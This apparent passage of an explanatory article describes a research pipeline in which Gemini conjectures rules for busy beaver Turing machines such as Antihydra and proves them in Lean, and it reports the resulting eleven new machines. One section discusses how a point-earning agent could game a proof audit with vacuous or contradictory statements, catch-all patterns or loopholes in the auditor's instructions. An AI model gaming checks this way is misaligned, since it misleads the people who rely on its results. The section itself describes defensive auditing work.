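Next, the program removes the counts, leaving a pattern that consists of the sequence of blocks, the state and the direction of the head. For example, the tapes 1^2 0 1^8 E> and 1^4 0 1^14 E> have the same pattern. The cuts matter because a stray symbol, like the leftover 0 above, would give a tape a different pattern.

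Finally, the program ranks the patterns by how many different configurations each one contains, and keeps the top 100.

The most common patterns are not necessarily the most informative. According to Antihydra's known step counts, the machine reaches the useful pattern, a configuration of the form A(a, b), only 15 times in 5 million steps, the last being A(10, 2292) at step 3,160,773. In between, it moves a gap through the long block of 1s, and it is in state E on that gap about 3,000 times. Antihydra's tape takes few shapes, so both patterns are probably in the top 100. On a machine with a messier tape, the pattern that explains its behaviour could fall outside the top 100.

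### Conjectures written as Python functions

For each pattern, the program pairs the counts at every visit with the counts at the next visit. One such pair for Antihydra is (2, 1, 8) → (4, 1, 14), where the middle 1 stands for the single 0 between the blocks. The pair omits the many other patterns the machine passes through between the two visits.

The compression loses no information, so a pattern and its counts determine the whole configuration, which determines everything the machine does next. Some function must therefore map each set of counts to the next, as long as the machine returns to the pattern. Nobody knows in advance whether that function is simple enough to write down.

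Gemini receives the list of pairs and has to write such a function in Python. In slightly shortened form, the first attempt that Dos Santos and colleagues show for Antihydra is:

```
def next_counts(x, y, z):
    k = z // 2              # half of z, rounded down
    if z % 2 == 0:          # z is even
        return x + 2, 1, 3*k + 2
    return x - 1, 1, 3*k + 3
```

Here x and z are the lengths of the two blocks of 1s, called a and b in Antihydra's rules.

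Asking for code makes the conjecture easy to test. A verbal description such as "the second block grows by about half" is ambiguous, but a function returns a definite answer for any counts. The pipeline runs the function on every recorded pair and calculates the share it gets right, so neither a person nor another language model has to judge whether the idea sounds plausible.

Writing rules as Python functions also lets the system use any condition, whereas a program that fits formulas to data can find only the kinds of rule its designer thought of. For `1RB1RB_1LC0RE_---1LD_0RA1LB_1RA1LF_0LE1LE`, one of the eleven new machines, the rules that the system proved compare two of the counts and sometimes test whether a third is even.

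Gemini has few examples to learn from, though. Antihydra's run supplies at most 14 pairs, eight with an even b and six with an odd one. A longer simulation would hardly help, because the step counts grow with the square of b and each round therefore takes about 9/4 times as long as the previous one. Running the machine ten times as long would add about three pairs, and even ten trillion steps would give only about 32 in total.

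In all six odd examples, a is also at least 6. The function above fits them all, but it's wrong. If a is 0 and b is odd, it predicts a block of −1 ones, but the machine halts.

### Testing conjectures on made-up tapes

Gemini can run experiments to find such gaps. It chooses a set of counts, and a simulation tool builds the corresponding tape, puts the machine in the right state and runs it. The tool stops when the machine returns to the pattern, halts or has taken 128,000 steps.

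In the Antihydra example, the model tests the counts (0, 1, 9). There are no 1s on the left, so the tape is nine 1s in a row. According to Antihydra's step formula, the machine halts after 83 steps, in state F reading a 0. The model then adds a branch for this case to its function. Volunteers have never encountered this case in Antihydra's actual run.

A rule for a pattern should hold for every tape of that shape, whether or not the machine could ever produce that tape from a blank start, because the machine's next step depends only on its current configuration. However, some of the effort may go into branches that never occur on the real run.

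The limit of 128,000 steps restricts how large the counts can be. For Antihydra, a query can finish if b is at most about 400, which is plenty for comparing odd and even values. On a machine that needs exponentially many steps to return to its pattern, only very small counts would fit within the limit.

The model has up to five turns to query and revise. It then translates the finished function into ordinary mathematical rules and, where possible, combines repeated applications of a rule into one. In Antihydra, for example, j passes of the gap remove 2j ones from its left and add 3j ones to its right, so one rule with a variable j can replace j updates.

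Dos Santos and colleagues call the tool essential, but they don't report a run without it, so it's hard to say how many conjectures it saved. Its value is clear for Antihydra's halting rule, because no feasible simulation would have shown the missing branch.

### The requirement of perfect predictions

A conjecture goes on to the proof stage only if it correctly predicts every transition from both the original run and the queries. This standard is reasonable because the machine has no randomness, so a wrong prediction can't be due to noise.

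Because the model has already been given the answers, it could score 100 percent on the test with a function that merely lists all the recorded pairs. The filter also can't detect errors in cases that appear in neither the run nor the queries.

The published Antihydra example contains an error of this kind. The paper gives the final rule for odd b, A(a, 2k + 1) → A(a − 1, 3k + 3), for all k ≥ 0, but the rule is correct only for k ≥ 1. For k = 0, it takes A(1, 1) to A(0, 3), whereas following the instruction table by hand gives A(0, 9). When the right-hand block has only a single 1, the machine fills the 0 between the blocks and merges them. The error doesn't affect whether Antihydra halts, because its run begins with b = 4 and b only grows. But a function containing the error would pass the filter unless the model happened to try b = 1.

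Dos Santos and colleagues applied the method in two passes. The first covered all the machines and gave Gemini one attempt at each pattern. A machine became a candidate if at least two of its conjectures were perfect. The second pass covered only the candidates and allowed four attempts per pattern. The pipeline then tried to prove the conjectures that passed the filter in the second pass.

### Grey boxes

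Dos Santos and colleagues say they treat the machines as "grey boxes". The system sees the tape, the state and the head position at every step, whereas an observer of a black box sees only what goes in and what comes out. But while it is looking for rules, the system doesn't analyse the instruction table that produces those steps. The table matters later, when the system has to prove that the rules follow from it.

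Dos Santos and colleagues argue that the approach could in principle work for programs in any general-purpose language, such as Python or C++. They haven't tried this, and they would need to replace the compression, which relies on a program's memory being a row of symbols.

The disadvantage is that the system ignores useful information in the machine's table. According to Antihydra's table, the machine can enter state F, where it halts on a 0, only from state E, after reading a 0 and moving left. It therefore halts exactly when it is in state E on a 0 and the cell to the left also holds a 0. From the table, one can work backwards to the tapes that cause it to halt. A system that uses only the machine's observed behavior has to come up with such a tape without that guidance.

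### What the search can miss

The search only works if the machine's tape keeps returning to the same sequence of blocks, and some machines' tapes never do. Whenever Skelet #17's list of numbers gets longer, the tape gains blocks and so has a new pattern, which means no single pattern covers the run. A binary counter poses a similar problem, because its digits form a different sequence of blocks for almost every number. bbchallenge's *BB(2,5)* describes four of the remaining holdouts with two states and five symbols as resembling one-dimensional cellular automata. These change all the cells in a row at once according to their neighbours, and the results often have no fixed block structure.

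The compression also considers only strings of at most eight symbols. It breaks longer repeating units into pieces, so each repetition adds more blocks to the pattern. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the contributor XnoobSpeakable ran the Ligockis' software on a list of 2,728 six-state holdouts, with blocks of up to 100 symbols and other generous settings, and settled 11 of them.

The model can miss a rare branch of a rule. If a machine behaves differently for one count in a thousand, a few dozen examples will probably not include such a case, and nothing in particular would lead the model to query one. The conjecture would then pass the filter with a branch missing.

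Finally, a machine may take too long to settle down. A 5-million-step sample of Skelet #1 contains no trace of the loop it eventually enters. The new machines settle much sooner. The proved rules apply from the third step for `1RB1RD_0LC1RA_0RA1LC_1RA1LE_1RF0LD_---0RE`, and from step 162 for `1RB1LA_1LC0RE_1LF1LD_1RE0LC_1LB1RA_---0LA`. The search may well favour such machines, so we can't infer from these examples how many others settle late.

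### Known Cryptids that are not among the candidates

The search misses some machines whose rules people already knew. Dos Santos and colleagues' list of 52 candidates leaves out Antihydra, which should be an easy case because its rules are short and they use it to explain the method. It also leaves out the other 17 six-state Cryptids that the community recognised in August.

These machines may not have been part of the search. The 1,094 six-state holdouts come from a list that mxdys shared on 29 June 2026, according to bbchallenge. Antihydra should be on any such list, since nobody knows whether it halts, and the paper also counts the 18 Cryptids among the holdouts. But it says the system ran on "unclassified machines", which could mean that the recognised Cryptids were left out.

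By November, BusyBeaverWiki listed two further six-state Cryptids and six "potential Cryptids", chaotic machines such as BMO1. Seven of these eight are among the candidates. It would be very surprising if a search that found those seven missed all 18 recognised Cryptids, some of which have simpler rules. The comparison isn't perfect, because the paper may have drawn attention to some of the eight, but it still seems much more likely that Dos Santos and colleagues left the 18 out than that the search failed on all of them.

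The results for machines with more symbols are less encouraging. For three states and three symbols, the paper lists the four remaining holdouts as the input and reports no candidates. According to bbchallenge's *BB(3,3)*, one of the four is Bigfoot, and another is a potential Cryptid that volunteers expect to halt after running longer than the current champion. If Bigfoot was included, the search missed a machine whose complete rules fit in a six-row table. Even if it wasn't, the search found nothing in the other potential Cryptid.

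For two states and five symbols, the paper counts 65 holdouts, including Hydra and a close relative, the Bonus Cryptid. Neither of these is a candidate, but the search selected two other machines. One is `1RB3LA1LA1RA1RA_2LB2RA---4RB1LB`, which is among five potential Cryptids that bbchallenge lists. The search selected none of the other four, although one of them also behaves chaotically and differs from the selected machine only in having `3RA` in place of the last `1RA` in state A.

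The other candidate belongs to a family of 14 closely related machines, and the search did not select the other 13. A volunteer has since proved, with the help of AI, that all 14 run forever. A small change to a machine's table can alter its behaviour completely, so closely related machines may not have equally simple rules. But the search made only one attempt at each pattern and required at least two perfect conjectures, so chance could easily have decided some of these cases.

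One example of consistency is the fifth problem of the Beaver Math Olympiad. It corresponds to three six-state machines that carry out the same computation from different starting states, and all three are candidates.

A machine's absence from the candidate list is therefore only weak evidence that it has no simple arithmetic rules. Giving Gemini four attempts per pattern on every holdout, not just the 52 candidates, would show how many machines the first pass missed through bad luck. Including Antihydra and the other recognised Cryptids in the search would directly measure how often it succeeds.

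## How the rules are proved in Lean

A conjecture can match every recorded transition and still be wrong about the next one. Dos Santos and colleagues therefore wanted a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean 4, that the rules follow from the machine's instruction table for any counts.

### What makes a set of rules correct

A set of rules can stand in for the machine if it meets three conditions:

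- Every rule is true. For all counts that the rule covers, the machine gets from the rule's input to its result in at least one step. If the result is "halt", the machine halts.
- The machine reaches the rules' starting configuration from a blank tape.
- The rules are closed. The starting configuration matches the input of some rule, and so does every result except "halt".

One of the eleven new machines, `1RB1RC_1LC1LC_1RE0LD_1LB1RF_---1RA_0RD1RD`, has rules short enough to check for closure by eye. The rules use two patterns, C0 and C1. In C0(a, b, c), the tape holds 2a + 2 ones, then 2b + 2 more ones, a 0, and 2c + 2 ones. The machine is in state E, with its head on the first 1 of the second group. C1(a, b, c) is the same except for one extra 1 at the left end.

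| b | c | C0(a, b, c) leads to | C1(a, b, c) leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | halt | halt |
| 0 | 1 | C1(2, 2, a + 1) | C0(1, 0, a + 3) |
| 0 | 2 or more | C0(1, a + 3, c − 2) | C1(2, a + 3, c − 2) |
| 1 or more | 0 | C1(a + 1, 0, b − 1) | C0(a + 2, 0, b − 1) |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | C0(a + 3, b − 1, c − 1) | C1(a + 3, b − 1, c − 1) |

The five rows cover every possible b and c, and every result other than "halt" is again a C0 or C1 whose counts are at least 0, so some row always applies.

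The top row is easy to verify by hand. The head starts on the first of two 1s, which are followed by a 0, two more 1s and then blank tape. The machine crosses the two 1s in states E and A and fills the 0 in state C. It repeats this on the next two 1s and the blank cell after them. It then reads a 0 in state E, has no instruction for that case, and halts on the seventh step. The head never moves left, so the number of 1s to the left of its starting position makes no difference.

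From a blank tape, the machine reaches C1(2, 2, 0) after 100 steps. The rules then give C0(4, 0, 1), C1(2, 2, 5), C1(5, 1, 4), C1(8, 0, 3), C1(2, 11, 1) and so on.

When all three conditions hold, the machine halts if and only if the rules reach "halt". If the rules reach "halt", joining the steps behind each rule gives a run of the machine from the blank tape to a halt. If the rules never reach "halt", there is always another rule to apply because they are closed, and each rule takes the machine at least one step further. After n rules, the machine has run for at least n steps without halting. This is true for every n, so the machine never halts.

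The requirement of at least one step prevents a false proof that any machine runs forever. On every machine, C0(a, b, c) leads to itself in zero steps. Without the requirement, this statement would count as a rule, and it could be applied forever without the machine taking a step.

Two rules can safely cover the same configuration. The machine has only one possible run, so if both rules are true, both results lie on that run.

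### A small lemma and the proof of a whole rule

Proofs of individual rules consist largely of statements about the head crossing a block of unknown length. Antihydra, for example, has the instruction `1RE` for reading a 1 in state E. If L and R stand for whatever is on the tape on either side of a block of n ones, the claim is that

L E> 1ⁿ R leads to L 1ⁿ E> R in n steps.

The proof is by induction on n. If n is 0, there is nothing to cross and the two configurations are the same. Now assume the claim holds for some n, and consider a block of n + 1 ones. The first step moves the head past the first 1 and gives the configuration L1 E> 1ⁿ R. By the assumption, with L1 in place of L, the head crosses the remaining n ones in n steps, for a total of n + 1 steps.

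A person can write this proof in a few lines, but Lean needs two details that people tend to skip. First, the assumption has to hold for every L, because the tape to the left of the head changes after the first step. Second, Lean needs a proof that a 1 followed by n ones is the same string as n ones followed by a 1.

BusyBeaverWiki builds a proof of Antihydra's even rule, A(a, 2k) → A(a + 2, 3k + 2), from pieces like this one:

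| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| k − 1 passes of the gap through the right-hand block | 3k² + 3k − 6 |
| A last sweep to the right, then back to the left-hand block | 6k + 4 |
| Crossing the left-hand block in state C | a |
| Turning round at its far end | 5 |
| Crossing back in state E | a + 2 |
| Narrowing the space between the blocks to one cell | 6 |
| Crossing the right-hand block in state E | 3k |

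The total is 2a + 3k² + 12k + 11, the step count of the even rule. The two crossings in state E use the lemma above. The top row, which covers k − 1 passes, needs a second induction. The first pass takes 12 steps and each later pass takes six more than the one before, so together they take 3k² + 3k − 6 steps.

### Informal proofs come first

The main pipeline drafts ordinary mathematical proofs before attempting anything in Lean. It splits each conjecture into cases, such as even and odd b, and treats each case as a separate rule.

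Gemini 3.1 Pro works on each rule in three roles. As the generator, it writes a proof that follows the tape from the rule's input to its result. As the correctness evaluator, it scores the proof 1 if every step is right and clearly shown, 0.5 for small calculation errors or missing steps, and 0 for fatal errors of logic, serious omissions or transitions the machine doesn't make. As the format evaluator, it scores the proof's structure and clarity on the same scale. If either score is below 1, the generator uses the criticisms to revise the proof, for up to four rounds.

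The same model writes and marks the proofs, so it may well miss some of its own mistakes. A faulty proof that gets full marks wastes time, but Lean checks the final result, so a false rule can't be accepted. Rejecting a correct proof is probably worse. A rule goes on to Lean only if one of its proofs gets full marks, and a correct proof can lose marks just for being badly written. Dos Santos and colleagues don't report how many conjectures the pipeline lost at this stage.

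### The Lean agent and its library

The next stage is an agent that also runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and can use Lean directly. It receives the machine's definition, the informal proofs and a first attempt at the formal statements, including that the machine and the rules are equivalent and that the rules are closed. It also receives target theorems about whether the machine halts, which remain unproved for all eleven new machines.

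Dos Santos and colleagues adapted and extended BusyLean, a library by the bbchallenge contributor Jason Yuen, and gave the agent the library's definitions and lemmas so that it doesn't have to build the theory of Turing machines from scratch. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes BusyLean as a formalisation of mathematics from bbchallenge and from busycoq, an older project for the proof assistant Coq. Yuen's wiki page, *User:Int-y1*, lists earlier Coq proofs that Skelet #15, #26 and #33 never halt.

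The creator of busycoq, meithecatte, in *[Decider] Cyclers*, described two definitions of a Turing machine. One specifies which configuration follows which, with infinite lists for the tape, and the other is a function that a computer can run. Busycoq includes a proof that the two agree. The first kind of definition suits statements about blocks of unknown length, such as the crossing lemma, while the second makes it easy to run a machine from a particular tape.

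These definitions need care because textbooks and libraries define Turing machines differently. In one model in mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, an instruction either writes a symbol or moves the head. A busy beaver machine does both in one step, so translating it directly into that model would change the step counts. Google DeepMind's *Turing Machines, Busy Beaver version*, part of a project called Formal Conjectures that states open problems in Lean, gives a definition that combines the two actions and allows for an extra halting state. Dos Santos and colleagues thank Paul Lezeau for developing the project's formalisation of Turing machines and for helping to express in Lean the notation that marks the head with an arrow.

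The agent divides its work among four roles, which take turns in a shared workspace:

- The Problem Setter writes the rules and theorems as Lean statements, and revises them if they turn out to be unprovable.
- The Planner breaks the task into smaller lemmas and looks for gaps in the proofs so far.
- The Writer writes the Lean proofs, with the informal ones as a guide.
- The Critic examines the statements and proofs, and decides when the work is finished.

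Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. It then treats the statement as true and issues a warning, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. The agent succeeds only when the Critic confirms that all the required theorems compile with no `sorry` and no unauthorised axioms. If this hasn't happened after 72 hours, the agent stops.

### Why the agent may change the rules

Systems that translate mathematics into Lean usually assume the informal text is correct and try to reproduce it line by line. If the text leaves out a condition, the translated statement may be false and therefore impossible to prove.

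For example, Dos Santos and colleagues' background section gives Antihydra's even rule as A(a, 2k) → A(a + 2, 3k + 2) for all k ≥ 0, but the rule fails when k = 0. The proof above uses k − 1 passes, so it needs k ≥ 1. When k = 0, the right-hand block is empty, so the machine writes a 1, steps left onto the adjacent 0 in state F, and halts without reaching A(a + 2, 2).

If the agent received this version of the rule, the Writer would get stuck on the case k = 0 and report the problem. The Problem Setter could then simulate the machine from A(0, 0), see it halt on the second step, and restrict the rule to k ≥ 1. Closure would need another check, since the narrower rule might leave some configuration without a rule. That doesn't happen here, because b never falls below 4 in Antihydra's run. If the missing case did matter, the Problem Setter could add a separate rule for it.

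The agent may change the rules, but not the machine's definition or the starting configuration. The rules only describe the run, so any set that meets the three conditions is acceptable, even if it looks nothing like the original conjecture. But if the agent altered an entry in the instruction table, it would be proving a theorem about a different machine. Changing the starting configuration would also prove the wrong theorem. For example, the machine in the first table halts after seven steps from C0(0, 0, 0), but this doesn't show what it does from a blank tape.

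This freedom seems to suit the problem, because the conjectures come from limited data and often need small corrections, and no particular set of rules has to be kept. But nobody knows in advance exactly what the final theorem will be, so someone has to read it afterwards.

### The follow-up run with Gemini 3.8 Flash

After the main pipeline finished, Dos Santos and colleagues gave the remaining unproved candidates to a general-purpose research agent that used a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent had access to all their code and results and could choose which machines to work on. It earned points for each acceleration, and more points for more compressed ones. Seven of the eleven new machines come from this run.

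The paper includes the prompt for one candidate, suspect 32. The agent's task is to produce the rules and the Lean proof together, whereas the main pipeline has separate stages for conjectures, informal proofs and formal proofs. The prompt refers the agent to the finished proof for suspect 9 as a model and sets a target of fewer than 15 rules, with no redundant or overlapping patterns. The target can't have been strict, because the published system for `1RB1LE_1RC1RA_0LD1RB_1LE1LD_1RF0LA_---0RE`, another machine from this run, has 16 rules.

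The agent has to prove a theorem called `IsCryptid suspect_32_tm`. The name is misleading, since Lean can't prove that a question is still open. In the prompt, `IsCryptid` refers to a closed system of patterns and rules, which even simple machines can have. For example, a machine that keeps writing 1s to the right needs only one rule, 1ⁿ A> → 1ⁿ⁺¹ A>, and obviously never halts.

The follow-up run used a newer model, a freer procedure and worked examples to imitate, so it is unclear which of these led to its success. Running the main pipeline with Gemini 3.8 Flash would be a useful comparison.

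### Proofs that compile but establish nothing useful

An agent that earns points for compiled proofs may produce worthless proofs that compile. The prompt therefore includes instructions for a second agent, an auditor, which rejects proofs with any of several defects.

A rule can have a contradictory condition, such as applying only when n is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such n exists, so the rule is true of every machine, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A contradiction in the main theorem's assumptions is more serious. Suppose the theorem begins "if all these rules are true, then the machine halts exactly when …" and one of the rules is false. The theorem is then true whatever its conclusion, so it gives no information about the machine.

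An empty set of patterns causes a similar problem. Closure is a condition on every pattern in the set, so an empty set satisfies it automatically. The auditor also rejects a single pattern that matches every configuration. With such a pattern, the machine's own instruction table becomes a closed set of rules. Each rule is true and takes one step, and together they cover every configuration, so they meet all three correctness conditions without speeding anything up. The conditions guarantee that the rules are correct, but the auditor or a human reader still has to judge whether they are useful.

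The rules may also describe configurations that the machine never reaches from a blank tape. In the main pipeline, Dos Santos and colleagues checked by direct simulation that the machine reaches the configuration where the rules start. The follow-up run required a Lean theorem that the machine gets there from a blank tape in at least one step. For some machines this is a short calculation. `1RB1RD_0LC1RA_0RA1LC_1RA1LE_1RF0LD_---0RE`, from the main pipeline, writes a 1 and moves right, turns back at the blank cell, and passes over the 1, which puts it in its first pattern after three steps.

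Gaps between the cases are easier to miss. Without the second row of the table of C0 and C1 rules, the remaining rules would all still be true, but none would apply when the run goes from C1(2, 2, 0) to C0(4, 0, 1), where b = 0 and c = 1. The auditor requires the rules to cover every allowed combination of counts.

The last of these traps comes from subtraction. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. The first Python function for Antihydra predicted a block of −1 ones, which was obviously a mistake. In Lean, the same formula would give a block of length 0, which looks harmless. That rule would be false, so nobody could prove it. But other statements are true only because subtraction stops at zero, and a reader assuming ordinary arithmetic would misunderstand them. The auditor therefore requires a proof that the number subtracted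 is never larger than the number it is subtracted from. Avoiding subtraction is often simpler. For example, the last C0 rule in the table appears in the paper as C0(a, b + 1, c + 1) → C0(a + 3, b, c).

### The permitted axioms and the mechanical checks

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The audit permits three, all of them standard:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
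| `Quot.sound` | Treating related objects as equal after grouping them together |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking an element from any collection known to be non-empty |

The Rocq proof of BB(5) uses one extra axiom, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. In Lean, this is a theorem that follows from `Quot.sound`.

The prompt bans `Lean.ofReduceBool`. This axiom lets Lean accept the result of compiled code without repeating the calculation in its kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Compiled code could run a machine for many steps much faster, but anyone relying on the proof would then have to trust the compiler too.

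The proof must compile without errors, warnings or `sorry`. Its declarations must exactly match those in the original problem file, so the agent cannot change the machine. The audit also exports the whole proof from Lean and runs it through an independent checker, in case the proof depends on a bug in Lean itself.

Ordinary programs can carry out all of these checks, with little room for argument. But deciding whether a pattern is really a catch-all takes judgment, and in this audit another language model decides. The agent that writes the proof sees the auditor's instructions beforehand, which helps it avoid mistakes but could also make it easier to find a loophole they don't cover.

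### What people checked

Dos Santos and colleagues write that they manually validated all the final Lean statements, including the machine definitions, starting configurations and closure theorems. However, the caption of their results table defines a symbol for machines whose rules the system formally proved but the researchers did not check by hand, and several machines that volunteers had already studied carry that symbol.

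The paper doesn't reconcile the two. All the marked machines come from the follow-up run, so the sentence in the main text may have been written before those results. Or the researchers may have read the statements for every machine but checked the rules themselves only for some. The discrepancy doesn't affect the eleven new machines, because the symbol applies only to machines with earlier analyses. For the marked machines, it is safest to assume that nobody has read the statements closely, and to rely only on the compiler and the auditor.

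To check the statements for one machine, a person has to compare the instruction table with the machine's code, look at the starting configuration, and confirm that the closure theorem covers the listed rules. All the machines can share the definitions of a step and of halting, so a person would need to read those carefully only once.

Dos Santos and colleagues say that all the Lean proofs are in a public GitHub repository, which would let others repeat these checks. In the prompt for suspect 32, each candidate has its own folder for the agent's proof, and a separate file called `problem.lean` contains the declarations that the agent must not change.

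Lean's guarantee applies to those files, not to the rules as printed in the paper, which can omit a condition, as in the Antihydra example. The halting rule in the paper's background section is stated for all k ≥ 0, but its running time of 3k² + 9k − 1 steps is negative when k = 0.

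## What was proved: eleven new machines and fifteen already studied

Dos Santos and colleagues proved rules for 26 machines in all. Eleven of them had no documented analysis, and volunteers had already studied the other fifteen. The counts by version of the problem are:

| Problem | Holdouts at the start | Candidates | New machines proved | Studied machines proved | Candidates without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
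| BB(6) | 1,094 | 50 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| BB(2,5) | 65 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BB(3,3) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,163 | 52 | 11 | 15 | 26 |

About one holdout in 22 became a candidate, and half of the candidates ended up with a proof. Dos Santos and colleagues don't say at which stage the other 26 failed.

The 26 machines amount to 24 different problems, because they include all three equivalent versions of the fifth Beaver Math Olympiad problem, BMO5.

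Most of the proofs came from the follow-up run with Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| | New machines | Studied machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pipeline | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Follow-up run | 7 | 11 | 18 |

Most of the paper describes the main pipeline, which proved rules for only 8 of the 52 candidates. A follow-up run with access to the earlier proofs proved rules for 18 of the remaining 44.

### The eleven new machines

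The numbers below follow the order of the paper's appendix. The last column shows which machines the contributor dyuan01 had already named on Discord as holdouts with a high "complexity score".

| No. | Machine | Source | Named on Discord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `1RB1LD_1RC0RA_1LA1RE_0LA0LB_0RB1RF_---1RD` | main pipeline | no |
| 2 | `1RB1RD_0LC1RA_0RA1LC_1RA1LE_1RF0LD_---0RE` | main pipeline | yes |
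| 3 | `1RB1RB_1LC0RE_---1LD_0RA1LB_1RA1LF_0LE1LE` | main pipeline | yes |
| 4 | `1RB0LF_1LC1RA_0RE0RD_---1LE_1LF1RC_1LC1LA` | main pipeline | yes |
| 5 | `1RB1RD_0LC1RA_1RA1LC_0RB1LE_1RF0LD_---0RE` | follow-up run | yes |
| 6 | `1RB0LF_1RC1RA_0RD0RB_1LE---_0LA1LE_1RD1LA` | follow-up run | no |
| 7 | `1RB0LC_0LC1RF_1LE1RD_0RC1RC_0LA1LA_---1RA` | follow-up run | yes |
| 8 | `1RB1LF_0RC1RD_1LA1LD_1LE0RA_---1LC_0LA1LA` | follow-up run | yes |
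| 9 | `1RB1RC_1LC1LC_1RE0LD_1LB1RF_---1RA_0RD1RD` | follow-up run | yes |
| 10 | `1RB1LE_1RC1RA_0LD1RB_1LE1LD_1RF0LA_---0RE` | follow-up run | yes |
| 11 | `1RB1LA_1LC0RE_1LF1LD_1RE0LC_1LB1RA_---0LA` | follow-up run | yes |

The rules are new, but nine of the eleven machines were already on a volunteer's list of complicated machines, which gave no rules for any of them. The community's wiki also mentioned machine 11, again without rules. The other two, machines 1 and 6, seem to have attracted no attention before.

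For most of the machines, the paper prints two sets of rules. The longer set includes some intermediate patterns, and the shorter set combines rules to remove them. The next table covers nine of the machines and uses the shorter set where there is one, which can start later in the run than the longer set. The letters a, b, c and d are the counters in the order the rules list them, and what they count differs from machine to machine.

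| No. | Starting counters | Reached after | Condition for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 13 steps | b is odd and c = 2a + 2 |
| 3 | (6, 2, 2) | 76 steps | b = a or b = a + 2 |
| 5 | (0, 2, 2) | 16 steps | b is odd and c = 2a + 2 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0) | 35 steps | a = 1 and c = 1 |
| 7 | (3, 0, 2) | 23 steps | b = 1 and c = 1 |
| 8 | (0, 9) | 74 steps | b − 2a is −1, 1, 12 or 14 (the last two only if a ≥ 1) |
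| 9 | (5, 2, 0) | 100 steps | b = c or b = c + 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0, 0), in a second pattern | 14 steps | c = 2b + 3 |
| 11 | (4, 0, 0, 3) | 162 steps | depends on whether a and b are even when c runs out |

Antihydra halts if a running count of odd and even numbers ever becomes too unbalanced. Most of these machines work differently. Machines 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10 halt if two lengths on the tape ever differ by exactly a fixed small constant. Machine 8 is the simplest example because it has only two counters.

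### Machine 8 in full

The pattern C(*a*, *b*) stands for a tape with two 1s, a 0, *a* pairs of 1s, another 0, and *b* 1s. The machine is in state A, with its head on the cell just after the first 0. The machine reaches C(0, 9) after 74 steps, and *b* is never less than 6.

Suppose first that b is odd, say b = 2c + 1. The right-hand block is then a single 1 followed by c pairs. The machine makes a series of passes over the tape. Each pass removes one pair from the left-hand block and one pair from the right-hand block, and adds six 1s to a new block at the far right. What happens next depends on which block runs out first:

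- If the left-hand block runs out while the right-hand one still has pairs, the machine reaches C(c − a, 6a + 6).
- If the right-hand block runs out and the left-hand one has at least two pairs left, the machine reaches C(a − c − 1, 6c + 9).
- If both run out together, or the left-hand block has exactly one pair left, the machine halts.

The last case is easy to check by hand when both blocks are empty. The head starts on a 0 with a single 1 after it. The machine fills in the nearby gaps, moves past the left end of the 1s, and halts on the tenth step in state E reading a 0. The machine halts if c = a, so b = 2a + 1, or if c = a − 1, so b = 2a − 1.

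If b is even and a is at least 1, the machine first leaves the a pairs to the left of the head and splits the right-hand block into b/2 − 2 pairs, a single 1 and four more pairs. It then runs the same kind of passes on these two groups of pairs. If the first group is longer by at least two pairs, the machine matches what remains of it against the pairs it left behind. These extra steps change the halting values to b = 2a + 12 and b = 2a + 14.

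The full set of rules is:

| b | Condition | C(a, b) leads to |
|---|---|---|
| odd | b > 2a + 1 | C((b − 1)/2 − a, 6a + 6) |
| odd | b = 2a + 1 or 2a − 1 | halt |
| odd | b < 2a − 1 | C(a − (b + 1)/2, 3b + 6) |
| even | a = 0 | C(b/2 − 2, 9) |
| even | a ≥ 1 and b < 2a + 12 | C(a + 6 − b/2, 3b − 6) |
| even | a ≥ 1 and b = 2a + 12 or 2a + 14 | halt |
| even | a ≥ 1 and b > 2a + 14 | C(b/2 − a − 7, 6a + 33) |

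From C(0, 9), they give:

| Configuration | b − 2a | Values of b − 2a that would halt |
|---|---|---|
| C(0, 9) | 9 | −1, 1 |
| C(4, 6) | −2 | 12, 14 |
| C(7, 12) | −2 | 12, 14 |
| C(7, 30) | 16 | 12, 14 |
| C(1, 75) | 73 | −1, 1 |
| C(36, 12) | −60 | 12, 14 |
| C(36, 30) | −42 | 12, 14 |
| C(27, 84) | 30 | 12, 14 |
| C(8, 195) | 179 | −1, 1 |

The machine would have halted at C(7, 30) if the right-hand block had held two fewer 1s. Two rounds after the end of the table, it reaches C(68, 156), where the difference is 20.

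A computer can continue this table for a very long time, because each round takes only a few additions and multiplications. But if the machine never halts, computing more rounds can't prove that.

A proof that the machine runs forever would need some property that every pair in the run has and no halting pair has. It is not enough that b is always divisible by 3 in the run, which holds because b starts at 9 and every rule produces a multiple of 3. This does rule out some halting pairs. For example, b = 2a + 1 is then possible only if a leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. But b = 2a + 12 requires a remainder of 0, the other two halting conditions require a remainder of 2, and all three remainders occur in the run, at a = 7, 27 and 8.

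There is still a reason to expect that the machine never halts. Apart from small constants, each round replaces 2a and b with their difference and three times the smaller one, so their sum grows by the smaller number. After 20 rounds the machine is at C(1003, 456), and the sum has gone from 9 to 2,462. The number of differences that cause a halt stays the same while the range of possible differences widens. If the differences were random, the chance of a halt after round 20 would be well below one per cent, and it would keep shrinking. As with Antihydra, though, the run is deterministic, so this estimate is not a proof.

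### Other machines that halt on an exact match

Machine 9 also shortens two blocks together. Its rules, shown above as an example of a closed system, use two patterns, C0 and C1. Dos Santos and colleagues later merge these into a single pattern C(a, b, c), where even values of a correspond to C0 and odd values to C1.

While b and c are both positive, each round takes 1 from both and adds 6 to a. If they start equal, they reach zero together and the machine halts. If b starts one larger, the machine reaches b = 1 and c = 0, and the next rule takes it to a halting configuration. Otherwise, the machine uses the leftover lengths to set up new values and begins another sweep. The first nine sweeps begin with these values of b and c:

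(2, 0), (2, 5), (11, 1), (10, 7), (26, 0), (7, 23), (25, 14), (47, 8), (31, 36)

None of them has b = c or b = c + 1.

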